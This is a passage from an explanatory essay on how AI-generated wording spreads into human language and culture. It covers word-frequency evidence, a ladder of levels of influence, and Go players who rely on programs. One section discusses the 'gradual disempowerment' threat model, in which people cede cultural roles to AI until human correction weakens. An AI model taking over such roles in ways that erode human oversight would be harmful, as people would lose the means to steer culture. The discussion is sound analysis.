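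Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose "delve" over "explore" 10 percent of the time and a model does so 50 percent of the time. Someone who gets a fifth of their English from the model will meet "delve" in 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 percent of cases. The model has changed what this person encounters, but they still decide what to say, and may drop "delve" on learning that it sounds like ChatGPT.

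Han derives four predictions. First, the words a model favours most should rise most among people, which the podcast data support. Second, when a new version of the model changes its preferences, people should follow after a delay. Third, words that become known as AI words should level off or decline. The decline of "delve" fits both the second and third predictions, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Fourth, if a model's output is less varied than people's, long exposure to it should make people's output less varied too. Han says existing studies do not establish this, and warns that even if they did, similar wording would not prove similar thinking.

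Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible changes as a ladder, from the easiest to detect to the most important.

| Level | Evidence they find | What would count against an AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Substantial, for academic, institutional and spoken English | Words change just as much where few people use AI |
| Phrases and templates | Emerging | Only AI-edited texts converge, not later unaided ones |
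| Framings and arguments | Experiments, within single sessions | The effect disappears after the session |
| Concepts and definitions | None yet | Concepts stay stable although people use AI heavily |

"Emerging" overstates the evidence for the second level. The experiments they cite measured texts written with AI, and the share of four-word phrases that CHI papers have in common had returned to its earlier level by 2026. They also treat the appearance of AI wording in style guides, marking schemes and official templates as a separate sign that a habit has become a rule, but they find no systematic evidence that such wording has appeared there.

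The strongest argument for taking small effects seriously is that they can accumulate. If a fixed stock of AI phrases permanently replaced 5 percent of a field's remaining original wording each year, about half of that wording would be left after 14 years (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49), although no single year's change would look dramatic. The weak assumption is that the stock stays fixed. Models change every few months, and the most conspicuous AI words lasted about two years. The stock of AI patterns in Go has been steadier because a good corner pattern stays good.

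They add that AI could take over much of the repetition of existing phrases without changing how common any phrase is. Word counts would not reveal this, so researchers would need to know who or what wrote each text.

### Culture without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises the most serious long-term worry, that culture could lose its connection with human needs. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. A song or a belief spreads only if people take it up, and one that ruins the people who hold it tends to lose followers. If AI systems write most of the songs, recommend them and eventually make up much of the audience, that check weakens. This could happen without any system being hostile or taking power suddenly, because people could give up each role to a machine that does it better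 or more cheaply.

Human culture has never tracked human needs very closely. Cigarette advertising, for example, spread through human minds for most of the twentieth century. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this and reply that smokers eventually voted, sued and quit, and that their argument is about losing those means of correction. A stronger objection is that people remain the paying audience, so a song nobody likes earns nothing. That holds as long as people do the choosing. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that models also influence human judgment, because people's taste in wording comes partly from wording the models have supplied.

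Go again comes closest to a trial. The essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, on the forum LessWrong, describes players who let programs make their decisions, sometimes by cheating, and wrongly think they are learning. One reader's summary was that players have improved only in the first 60 moves, where they can imitate the machine. Shin and colleagues analyzed only the first 60 moves, so their data can't show what happens later, though the gains in moves 21 to 50 are hard to explain by memorization. Another reader objected that players had always copied strong openings without understanding them, long before AlphaGo.

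Neither side disputes that people still want to play Go. Beheim reports that the international Go community is the largest it has ever been, though humans have had no hope of beating the best program for years. People evidently value a game between two humans for more than the quality of the moves, and they may feel the same about songs and novels. But a game of Go is only worth watching if viewers know the players are human, and few listeners check who wrote a song.
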